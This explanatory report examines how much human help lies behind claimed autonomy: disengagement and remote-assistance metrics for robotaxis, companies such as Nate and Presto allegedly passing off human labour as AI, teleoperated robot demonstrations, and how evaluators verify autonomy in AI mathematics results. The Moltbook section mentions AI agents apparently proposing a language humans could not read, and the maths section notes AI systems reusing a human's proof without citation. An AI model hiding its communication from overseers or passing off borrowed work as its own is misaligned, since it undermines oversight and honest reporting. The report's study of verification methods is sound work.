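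For each disengagement, companies had to report the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. They also had to report each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. Anyone could then divide the miles by the number of disengagements. For example, a company with 100,000 autonomous miles and 20 disengagements would average 5,000 miles per disengagement.

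### How the same car gets different rates

Suppose two identical cars each need a takeover once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles on city streets. Each drives 100,000 miles, but one company tests mostly on freeways and the other mostly in the city.

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5,263 |
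| Car B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 + 90 = 91 | 1,099 |

Car A looks almost five times better than Car B only because of its routes. Even if it needed takeovers twice as often as Car B on both kinds of road, it would still score 2,632 and look better.

The usual remedy is to compare cars separately on each type of road, but California's reports didn't include enough data to do this. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement, but only the total miles driven across all roads. A reader could see that 10 of Car A's takeovers happened in the city, but not whether it had driven 10,000 or 50,000 miles there.

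The rate of takeovers also depends on what a company tells its test drivers. If a car does something doubtful 100 times in 100,000 miles, drivers told to take over whenever they are unsure will average 1,000 miles per takeover. Drivers told to wait until they are certain they need to take over might do so only 20 times, which raises the average to 5,000 miles but makes the test riskier. A contest that penalises each intervention can also tempt teams to hold back, but the referees can usually see the robot.

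### Which takeovers count

Companies also had to decide which takeovers met the definition. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles up to November 2015, or about one every 1,240 miles. In 69 of them, the driver took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13. Counting only those 13 would give one disengagement every 32,600 miles. Google disclosed both numbers, but outsiders could not check the simulator.

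Apple's report for 2018 contains an even larger jump. Apple initially recorded nearly every deactivation, and its rate for the year was about 1.1 miles per disengagement. In July it began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and from then on it reported about one every 2,000 miles. The new counting rule probably explains much of the jump, since the software may have improved that summer but is unlikely to have improved more than a thousandfold.

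In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 revision, the California DMV wrote that the old definition of a disengagement had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. But the text of the rule covered only deactivations that involved a failure or a safety need. A company that followed the text would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the DMV's description, and both could have defended their counts.

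Automotive Testing Technology International reported that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog took the 2017 figures as evidence that the cars still needed a human driver on board. Companies, by contrast, told the DMV that the rule led them to overreport deactivations that had nothing to do with safety.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

The DMV sided with the companies on this point. It said that disengagement reports had given it no meaningful insight into safety, and it left them out of the rules it announced on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists four replacements:

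- takeovers by test drivers in response to a system failure;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it;
- miles driven;
- hard braking, for test vehicles only.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* made these reports compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August if they took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must report every system failure that leads to a takeover, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. This rules out the kind of filtering Google's 13 cases would have allowed.

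The new rules also have gaps. The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a test driver grabs the wheel because working software has misjudged a gap in traffic, the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction. Companies must now give the coordinates of each failure, but they still don't have to break down their miles by type of road.

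The immobilisation reports fill a larger gap, because companies never had to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the last full reporting year. The DMV had learned of stuck cars mainly from social media and the news. The City and County of San Francisco had processed reports of 431 incidents involving Cruise's driverless cars by 16 August 2023 (CCSF, 2023). Some of those cars had blocked a lane for hours.

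### Help from a distance

A car stops driving itself when a test driver takes over, but it keeps driving itself during remote assistance, when a person sends it advice or a confirmation. For example, a car that meets an unusual road closure might send pictures to an assistant, who suggests a way around it. The DMV's new rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person far away does some of the steering, braking or accelerating in real time.

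Advice from a remote assistant does not deactivate autonomous mode, so it was not a disengagement under the old rule. Under the new rule, it does not normally count as an immobilisation unless someone has to retrieve or drive the car. However, the reporting form includes an option for a car moved by a remote assistant's command, so the boundary is unclear. A car could request advice every mile without recording a disengagement under the old rule or an immobilisation under the new one.

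Cruise gave the most detailed public figures on such advice in November 2023, after California had taken its driverless cars off the road. The New York Times had reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations staff per car, in a passage reproduced on the Nexa mailing list (2023). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Gizmodo reported that the company then told CNBC a session typically occurred every four to five miles.

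Teslarati reported that Vogt objected to the newspaper's count because it included sessions the cars started, many of which ended without human help because the car requested help early and then solved the problem itself. Most of the 1.5 workers per car must have been doing other jobs, since Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

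Cruise's figures are consistent with one another. If a car averaged 10 miles per hour in city traffic, it would take 27 minutes to travel 4.5 miles, and 3 per cent of that is about 49 seconds per session. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars, each needing attention 2 to 4 per cent of the time, would have been busy for 30 to 80 per cent of a shift. But "3 per cent of the time" sounds like much less help than "every four to five miles", so a company that publishes only one figure can choose the more flattering one.

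### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote sessions occurred and what share of them changed the car's plan. All seven declined to give the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Interiano (2026), replying for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". Motional, which develops robotaxis, reported that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages show that the reasons for remote help changed, but they can't show how often the cars needed it.

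Waymo has the most driving experience, with more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars driving over 4 million miles a week. Their tasks ranged from checking whether a car was clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo said its cars resolved the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answered. It withheld the number of requests as a trade secret but said the rate per mile had fallen.

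The staffing figures are consistent with a wide range of rates at which assistants help the cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. If each answer takes 30 seconds, assistants give one answer every 5.7 miles if they are busy half the time, or one every 57 miles if they are busy 5 per cent of the time.

Waymo also said that it had never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

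Tesla allows its remote operators more control. In its letter of 26 March, it said they could change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. They can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla did not answer the question about frequency, citing trade secrets.

Tesla also told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" ride service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. But Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) noted that the cars had a human observer in the front seat at launch. To show how much the service depended on these observers, Tesla would need to publish how often they intervened.

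Crash reports have since confirmed that remote operators sometimes drive. In July 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* reported that Tesla had sent the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a report classified as a remote-operator collision (Walford, 2026). *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) reports that an operator had steered a Model Y into a tree stump, causing little damage, and that Tesla had never before named a remote operator as the cause of a crash.

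By November, a newsletter critical of Tesla had found five cases in NHTSA's crash data in which remote operators intervened (Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). The author argued that these cast doubt on the cars' claimed level of autonomy. The cases prove that operators matter on some trips, but crash data leaves out every time an operator drove without a crash, so it can't be used to work out how often operators intervene.

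### Advice or dependence?

The companies argue that advising a car does not count as driving it. Aurora compares its assistants to the dispatchers who have long advised human truck drivers without being considered drivers themselves. The car's software stays in control, checks each suggestion against what it senses and can reject it. Waymo adds that its cars may request context even when they could confidently proceed, so a request does not necessarily mean that a car is stuck.

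Markey's office replies that cars which often need guidance still rely heavily on people, even if the software does the steering. It also doubts that the software reliably rejects bad advice, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation. The investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software can reject bad advice only if it detects the error, which may be difficult when it requested help because it could not interpret the situation.

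Both sides can be right, because a vehicle may be safe without help and still need a person to finish some trips. Aurora says a truck that gets no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional says its cars stay stopped if nobody can resolve the problem remotely, and that it may send someone out.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out across much of the city and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked for human confirmation, and that a sudden rise in requests had created a backlog. The delays added to the congestion. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo updated the software.

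Three facts would settle most of the argument: how many miles a car drives per request for help, what share of those requests the car needs answered before it can continue, and what it does when nobody answers. Miles per request can mislead on its own, as a comparison of two imaginary companies shows.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per request | 5 | 50 |
| Share of requests that need an answer | 2% | 80% |
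| Miles per necessary answer | 250 | 62.5 |
| If nobody answers | Pulls over | Waits in the traffic lane |

Company A's cars request help ten times as often but depend on people far less. This supports Waymo's view that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives. It is also a reason to publish all three figures instead of none.

The figures would still need a breakdown by type of road and by whether a passenger was in the car. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Requests per mile could therefore look about half as frequent as requests per mile with a passenger.

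Companies already have much of this data, since Waymo and Tesla both say they log every remote action. The share of requests for help that need an answer is harder to measure, because once a remote assistant has replied, nobody knows whether the car would have managed alone. A company could estimate it by delaying answers to a random sample of low-risk requests on quiet streets by a minute and recording how many cars carried on without help.

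## Products and demonstrations secretly run by people

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, presented a life-size figure in Turkish dress that played chess from behind a wooden cabinet. Before each game he opened the cabinet's doors in turn, showing clockwork and apparently empty space. A strong player inside slid out of sight as the doors opened. During the game, the player followed the moves through magnets in the pieces and worked the figure's arm with levers.

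The Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was still touring in the 1830s. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that it had a man inside. He reasoned, wrongly, that a real machine would always win. His better evidence was that an assistant named Schlumberger was never in sight during a game, and that the shows had stopped when Schlumberger fell ill. Poe was right but could not prove it. The proof came from people who knew the secret, including the last owner's son, who published a full account in 1857.

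### When hidden help becomes deception

A demonstration can hide a person without being dishonest. In "Wizard of Oz" experiments, designers have a hidden person play the part of software that does not exist yet, watch how people use it, and usually tell them afterwards. Companies also have staff step in for cases their software cannot handle, as robotaxi firms do with remote assistance. The help becomes deceptive when a company leads people to believe that a machine does a task that a person is actually doing, and the difference matters to their decisions. For example, someone buying shares in a company that sells an ordering machine would probably care whether a person typed in the orders, though a diner who gets the right burger may not.

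### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shop's website. When a customer tapped "buy", the AI would choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand.

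The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, also sued him. According to its complaint (SEC, 2025), a prospective investor's employee asked in February 2020 how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that, for "the automation piece only", success ranged from 93 to 97 per cent, and was above 99 per cent for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were then completing virtually every order. Success rates didn't answer the question, because an order that a contractor completes by hand also succeeds. A question about how many of the last 1,000 orders had involved a person would have been harder to sidestep.

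The same employee tried the app, and the purchase appeared to go through, but this test could not show whether software or call-centre workers had completed it. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete the investors' orders promptly. The list suggests that slow orders could have exposed the workers, since Saniger had told another investor that an average order took ten seconds. An investor could have tested this by placing 200 orders in the same minute from accounts the company did not recognise. Software with enough computing power would finish them all at about the same time, whereas 50 workers would need at least four rounds.

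Nate's wage bill would have been another clue. If a purchase takes four minutes by hand, 10,000 purchases take about 667 hours of work, and total wages double when orders double. Nobody is known to have caught Nate this way. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. In June 2021 an employee told him in a message that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

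PhilSTAR Life, quoting the indictment, reports that a disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 caused a backlog of orders and that Nate set up a backup call centre in Romania. The disaster would not have delayed orders processed by software. That autumn Nate also began using bots, simpler programs that worked only on the websites they were built for. The SEC accepts that the bots completed a significant share of orders, so its case is partly about what kind of automation Saniger had described, not only whether Nate used any.

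The news site The Information made the first public challenge in 2022, when it reported that Nate was using human labour instead of AI (Fortune, 2025). Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in a June client alert, *The First Real Test* (2026), that the judge in the criminal case had set a status conference for 5 November 2026, and that the civil case was moving more slowly because the SEC had to serve Saniger in Spain. The firm describes the matter as the first over AI claims to head towards trial instead of settlement.

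### Presto and the meaning of "non-intervention"

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking". The SEC found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers at other sites, including in the Philippines and India. A worker entered the order, and software read the confirmation back to the customer. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

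The version that Presto introduced in September 2022 needed a worker for every order. A more advanced version, on trial at a few restaurants from June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70 per cent of orders.

Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. It later disclosed that the rate, measured the same way, averaged 85 per cent across the restaurants using its own technology. Under the original version, then, about 85 of every 100 typical orders needed no help from restaurant staff, but those orders still needed help from people outside the restaurant.

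The narrower rate is reasonable to give a restaurant owner, who wants to know how often an employee has to stop making food and pick up a headset. But it was misleading for investors, who want to know whether Presto can add a thousand restaurants without hiring more people to type. In January 2023, a Presto executive complained that the company was quoting investors a figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

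Presto also didn't disclose that, until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology". It had little idea how much human help Hi Auto's system needed, so it lacked an adequate basis for saying that those units eliminated human order taking either.

Presto corrected itself in stages after learning of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used off-site workers. In November it added that "over 70%" of orders needed them, which was true only of the few restaurants trying the advanced version. In December it disclosed that most locations needed a worker for every order. After considering the company's finances and cooperation, the SEC ordered it to cease and desist from further violations and imposed no fine.

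### The legal test

Neither case requires a court to define autonomy. The SEC asks whether a company made a false statement or misled investors by leaving out a fact, and whether the point was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. In Presto's case, the SEC cited as evidence of materiality an analyst who covered the shares and had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no human was involved.

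The state of mind the SEC must prove depends on the provision it uses. It found that Presto had violated a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that requires only negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. Against Saniger, the SEC also relies on the main anti-fraud rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and alleges that he knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

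A demonstration can mislead just as a number can. Quinn Emanuel traces the approach to older cases, including one against the founder of the truck maker Nikola. According to the SEC, he promoted a video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million without admitting or denying the findings. A court would judge a robot video by what investors took it to show, regardless of the level of autonomy an engineer would assign the machine.

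The test has two limits as a check on claims about human help. It protects investors, so someone who only watches a misleading video must rely on other laws. It is also weaker against vague claims, which are harder to disprove than precise ones. A company that claims "95 per cent without intervention" can get into trouble if people do the work, but "powered by AI" may be nearly true of almost anything.

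### Tesla's Optimus robots

On 10 October 2024, Tesla showed about 20 of its Optimus humanoid robots to guests at an event near Los Angeles. The robots walked through the crowd, poured drinks and chatted. Chief executive Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus would one day walk dogs and babysit, but he did not mention in his webcast remarks that people were helping to operate the robots.

Some guests realized during the event that people were helping to run the robots. TechSpot listed several clues, including that each robot had its own voice, replied immediately and made matching gestures. It was reasonable to be suspicious of these in 2024, when speech software tended to pause before answering, but they would be weak evidence now. Much stronger evidence came when a guest asked, and the voice from the robot replied that a human was assisting it.

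People familiar with Tesla's Cybercab event later told Bloomberg that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the Optimus robots' conversations, while the robots walked without external control. According to the report, which The Star carried as *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled".

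Within a week Milan Kovac, a Tesla engineer working on Optimus, confirmed that the robots "were human assisted to some extent". Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted* quotes a longer statement in which he added that they had walked, balanced and danced by themselves for about four hours, with one fall. The company and the insiders therefore agree that people supplied much of the conversation and handling, while software kept the robots upright. Tesla had not explicitly claimed that the robots were fully autonomous, and an operator told the truth when asked. But the company let an audience that included investors and analysts form its own impression, and corrected that impression only afterwards.

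Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that Tesla's response also included a new video, with text stating that Optimus could explore unfamiliar spaces by itself. Exploring is a different task from bartending, so the video could not show how much of the bartending a person had done.

In the second episode, in December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot was handing out water bottles at the company's Miami showroom during an event called "The Future of Autonomy Visualized". It knocked some bottles over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Viewers thought the gesture looked like someone removing a virtual-reality headset, which would mean that an operator had left mid-run. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, notes that the cause is unknown and that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for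 comment.

The theory that the robot was copying an operator taking off a headset fits the footage well, particularly as Tesla had used operators before. But Tesla has also trained its robots on the movements of workers wearing motion-capture suits and headsets. If some recordings continued until the worker took the headset off, software trained on them might reproduce the gesture without an operator. A log of the commands the robot received in the seconds before it fell would show which explanation is right, but Tesla is not known to have published one.

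Musk has said that nobody was controlling the robot at other appearances, including a film premiere in October 2025 where an Optimus did kung fu beside the actor Jared Leto. Even if that is true, the robot may have been replaying a prepared routine.

### A 200-hour broadcast

Figure AI, a Californian robot maker, tried to answer such doubts in May 2026 by broadcasting its humanoid robots sorting packages from a moving belt. Human Progress, quoting Interesting Engineering, reports that the run began as a response to an eight-hour challenge from Scott Walter, an automation specialist, and lasted 200 hours, with the robots sorting nearly 250,000 packages.

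Viewers of a humanoid robot trial suspected a human operator when one robot moved a hand towards its head. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026), chief executive Brett Adcock says there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the software ran entirely on board. He explained that a robot turning left for packages always lifts its left hand out of the way. This defence is useful because anyone with the recording can check whether the hand goes up at every left turn, as it should if the gesture is part of how the robot moves.

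A company that broadcasts 200 hours of uncut footage cannot hide its failures by publishing only the good minutes. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, remarked that most shots in an earlier Optimus video lasted two or three seconds, and told NYU Tandon that scientific papers in his field always require uncut footage. Figure's totals from the broadcast work out to one package every 3 seconds for the first 50 hours and about 2.8 seconds for the remaining 150, so the pace did not slow over the run.

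The demonstration's length is much weaker evidence against teleoperation. Two hundred hours is only 25 eight-hour shifts, which a company with more than $1 billion in cash could easily staff. Viewers also can't see what travels over the network. Noqta reports that the software can trigger its own reset and carry on when a robot gets stuck. On screen, that would look the same as a reset sent by an engineer in another room.

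There is no evidence that anyone at Figure did this, and the simplest reading of the footage is that the robots worked alone. Figure could strengthen the case by letting an outsider cut the building's external connections and monitor the radio spectrum while the robots kept sorting. Analysing the timing of the 250,000 pick-ups could also help. Operators would probably differ in speed and style, so sudden changes every few hours would be suspicious, although these could also come from the robots swapping places when their four-hour batteries ran low.

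Working "without intervention" is also different from working "without failure". Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes Adcock as reporting "zero failures" for the first day. He cannot have meant that the robots presented every barcode correctly, because he told Bloomberg that the aim was to reach 90 per cent success at turning packages over for the barcode scanner.

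### Moltbook, where people could pass as machines

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, while humans watched. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. Within days, posts in which agents founded a religion or proposed a language that humans could not read had spread widely, and some commentators took them as signs that machines were organising themselves.

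But a person could tell an agent what to post, or post directly by sending the site the same kind of message an agent would. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found the site's database open to the internet. It listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found no mechanism for checking that an "agent" was an AI. People could therefore easily have written or directed posts, but these findings don't show how many posts they did write or direct.

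Ning Li tried to estimate that in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), using the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals to look for something to do, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one prompted by a person should post at less regular times. Li measured the regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3.9, 4.1, 4 and 4 hours give about 0.02, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.4.

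Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (about 15 per cent of active accounts) and those above 1 as influenced by humans (about 55 per cent). The rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments, which suggests bulk posting by a few owners more than a society of agents.

The lower cut-off probably misses many agents that were acting alone. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts one time in five scores about 0.89, which puts it in the middle group even though no human prompted it. The upper cut-off is more reliable because an agent following this pattern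 can never exceed 1, but one that posts in bursts in response to particular discussions could.

The method can also misclassify human-influenced posts as autonomous. A person can schedule prewritten posts at perfectly regular times. An owner can also instruct an agent to preach a new religion and then leave it alone for a week, so the timing would look autonomous although the idea was the owner's. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which the accounts classed as human-influenced tended to return first. This only partly supports the classification, because agents needed new access keys and attentive owners would have supplied them soonest, whether or not they also wrote the posts.

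### What exposed each case

Insiders and internal records have provided the strongest evidence of hidden operation. Outsiders watching the machines often guessed correctly, but could rarely prove it.

| Case | What first raised doubts | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Turk | An assistant's absence during games, and shows that stopped when he was ill | Accounts by people who knew the secret |
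| Nate | A news report in 2022 | Internal messages and automation figures cited by the authorities, still untested at trial |
| Presto | Executives' concerns, which stayed inside the company | Internal messages, and the company's own disclosures once the SEC was investigating |
| Optimus, 2024 | Voices, quick replies and an operator's honest answer | Insiders, then confirmation by a Tesla engineer |
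| Optimus, 2025 | A gesture before a fall | None either way |
| Figure | A hand moving towards a robot's head | None of teleoperation; the uncut footage supports the company |
| Moltbook | An open database and no check on who was posting | Timing patterns, which indicate human influence but cannot prove it for a single post |

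## How much of an AI mathematical result is the AI's own

A mathematical proof reveals even less about who produced it than a post on Moltbook does, because anyone can check its steps without knowing who came up with them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which covers AI systems for formal mathematics, says that a checked proof establishes a result but that the human contribution needs separate evidence. Mathematicians can now verify a proof millions of lines long within a day, but they still have to rely on someone's account of how it was produced.

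### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the models solved the same five problems and that each had only one submission.

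The IMO's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers and awarded 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, state that the model worked directly from the official problems and finished within the time limit. The company had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints for Olympiad questions, which is the kind of preparation that would help with an unseen exam. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's systems, which then needed two to three days.

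OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the company's model had followed the same rules as the students, without tools or internet access, and that three former Olympiad medallists had graded its proofs. So OpenAI had arranged both the run and the grading.

Even official grading at the IMO covered only the submitted solutions. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, IMO president Gregor Dolinar praised the clarity of Google DeepMind's solutions but said that the organisers "cannot validate the methods", including whether people were involved. The solutions would have earned the same 35 points if an employee had picked them as the best of several drafts, though there is no evidence that anyone did this.

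A model can also choose among its own drafts. Emily Riehl, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American article, compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution. This is an advantage over a student working alone, but it counts as human help only if a person chooses the solution. MathArena, which tested publicly available models on the same problems, had each model write 32 solutions and judge them in a knockout tournament, which used far more computing power but no human judgement.

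There is no public sign that the IMO's organisers closed this gap in 2026. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) did create a separate track for AI models that year, and its *Rules & Format* sets out the procedures and evaluation methods. Organisers of mathematics contests could close the gap most reliably by running the AI systems themselves, as Kaggle does in its offline contests.

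### First Proof

*First Proof* (February 2026) tested whether AI systems could solve research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". A group of mathematicians chose ten questions that they had answered but not published, posted the answers in encrypted form, and gave everyone about a week to attempt the questions. To count as autonomous, a system could not rely on people for any mathematical ideas or content, or for help isolating the core of the problem. A system would arguably still meet that standard if a person picked the best of its ten answers to a question, although picking well takes mathematical judgement.

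The organisers did not enforce the definition. Entrants ran their own systems, and nobody graded the answers formally. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomy in this first round as "not verified". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy".

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a paper by one of the entrants, describes Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, and gives a more detailed comparison of its results with those of its competitors. Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs.

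| Entrant | Human help, as Google DeepMind describes it | Problems solved, in the view of most experts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff pasted in the problems unchanged, and a preset prompt filtered the answers | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI acknowledged human guidance, the details of which were undisclosed | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| Researchers at Cursor, a coding company | None | 6 |

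Together the three entrants solved eight of the ten problems. Excluding OpenAI's guided solutions would remove only Problem 4 from that total, so doubts about the guidance hardly change what AI systems achieved as a group. The doubts matter much more for comparing the companies, because nobody can tell how many of its five problems OpenAI's model would have solved without human help.

Google DeepMind's total of six solved problems combines two runs with different versions of the underlying model. One run solved four problems and the other five, and the company counted a problem as solved if either run succeeded. Its paper reports both numbers, but a single run would have produced only four or five correct answers. Five of seven experts accepted the solution to Problem 8.

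The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round, in May and June, because they decided this was the only way to be sure about prompts and human interaction. They accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that call publicly available models. Each system was given ten new problems and had to solve them within 24 hours, with no further interaction. The organisers started each system on a fresh cloud computer under their control and required it to log its inputs, outputs and reasoning.

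Abouzaid and colleagues call autonomy under these conditions "near-guaranteed". The computers still needed outgoing connections to reach the models and download papers, and a hidden expert could have helped through those connections, a risk DARPA had tried to eliminate in the AI Cyber Challenge. But entrants had to agree to publication of the code and logs, so anyone who used such help would have risked exposure. Because of this control, the companies' strongest unreleased models could not take part.

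At least two expert referees judged each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. As in the first round, that total combines the successes of several systems. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. One solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the referees.

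The second round also showed that a system can work without human help and still take its main idea from a human. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several solutions followed his wording line by line and reused his labels, without citing him. Evaluators can use logs to confirm that nobody intervened, but they need to know the literature to recognise a borrowed argument.

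The organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026, with a similar procedure. For an informal public experiment in the summer, they asked participants for complete transcripts and a record of the resources used, but did not verify autonomy.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Few mathematical results come from a controlled test. Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose rating each result from ordinary research on two scales, so that a trivial result found by a machine alone is not mistaken for a great one.

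| Scale | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | H: primarily human | People produced the core mathematics, and AI at most helped with minor tasks such as literature searches or routine proofs |
| Autonomy | C: collaboration | People and AI both made essential contributions |
| Autonomy | A: essentially autonomous | AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention |
| Significance | 0: negligible novelty | Suitable for a contest or a doctoral student's exercise |
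| Significance | 1: minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper |
| Significance | 2: publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| Significance | 3: major advance | Worthy of the top five general mathematics journals |
| Significance | 4: landmark breakthrough | Of an importance seen about once in a generation |

They also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that lists in order what people asked or contributed and what each AI system produced, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. They published three:

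| Subject of the paper | What people did | What AI systems did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry | Asked for the constants for three families of groups, one after another | Gave a fully correct solution each time | A2 |
| Inequalities about networks | Posed a problem and a harder extension, then worked out the details of the second proof | Solved the first problem and outlined a proof of the second, including its crucial ideas | C2 |
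| A generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | Posed the original, proved one generalisation and asked for another, then extended that and proved it rigorously | Solved the original and proposed a wider generalisation, without a rigorous proof | C2 |

The eigenweights paper is the clearest case of autonomy. Three mathematicians had calculated some of these constants, called eigenweights, but did not know how to find them all. Aletheia found them all using techniques from another field, which the mathematicians did not know well. People chose the questions and wrote the final text, but Aletheia produced all the mathematical content.

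That supports the A for this result, but it is little evidence of how often Aletheia can do such work. The paper came from a wider test on research problems, and on most of them the system made no progress by itself. The card omits those failures. If it included the number of problems tried, readers could see how much selection went into the result.

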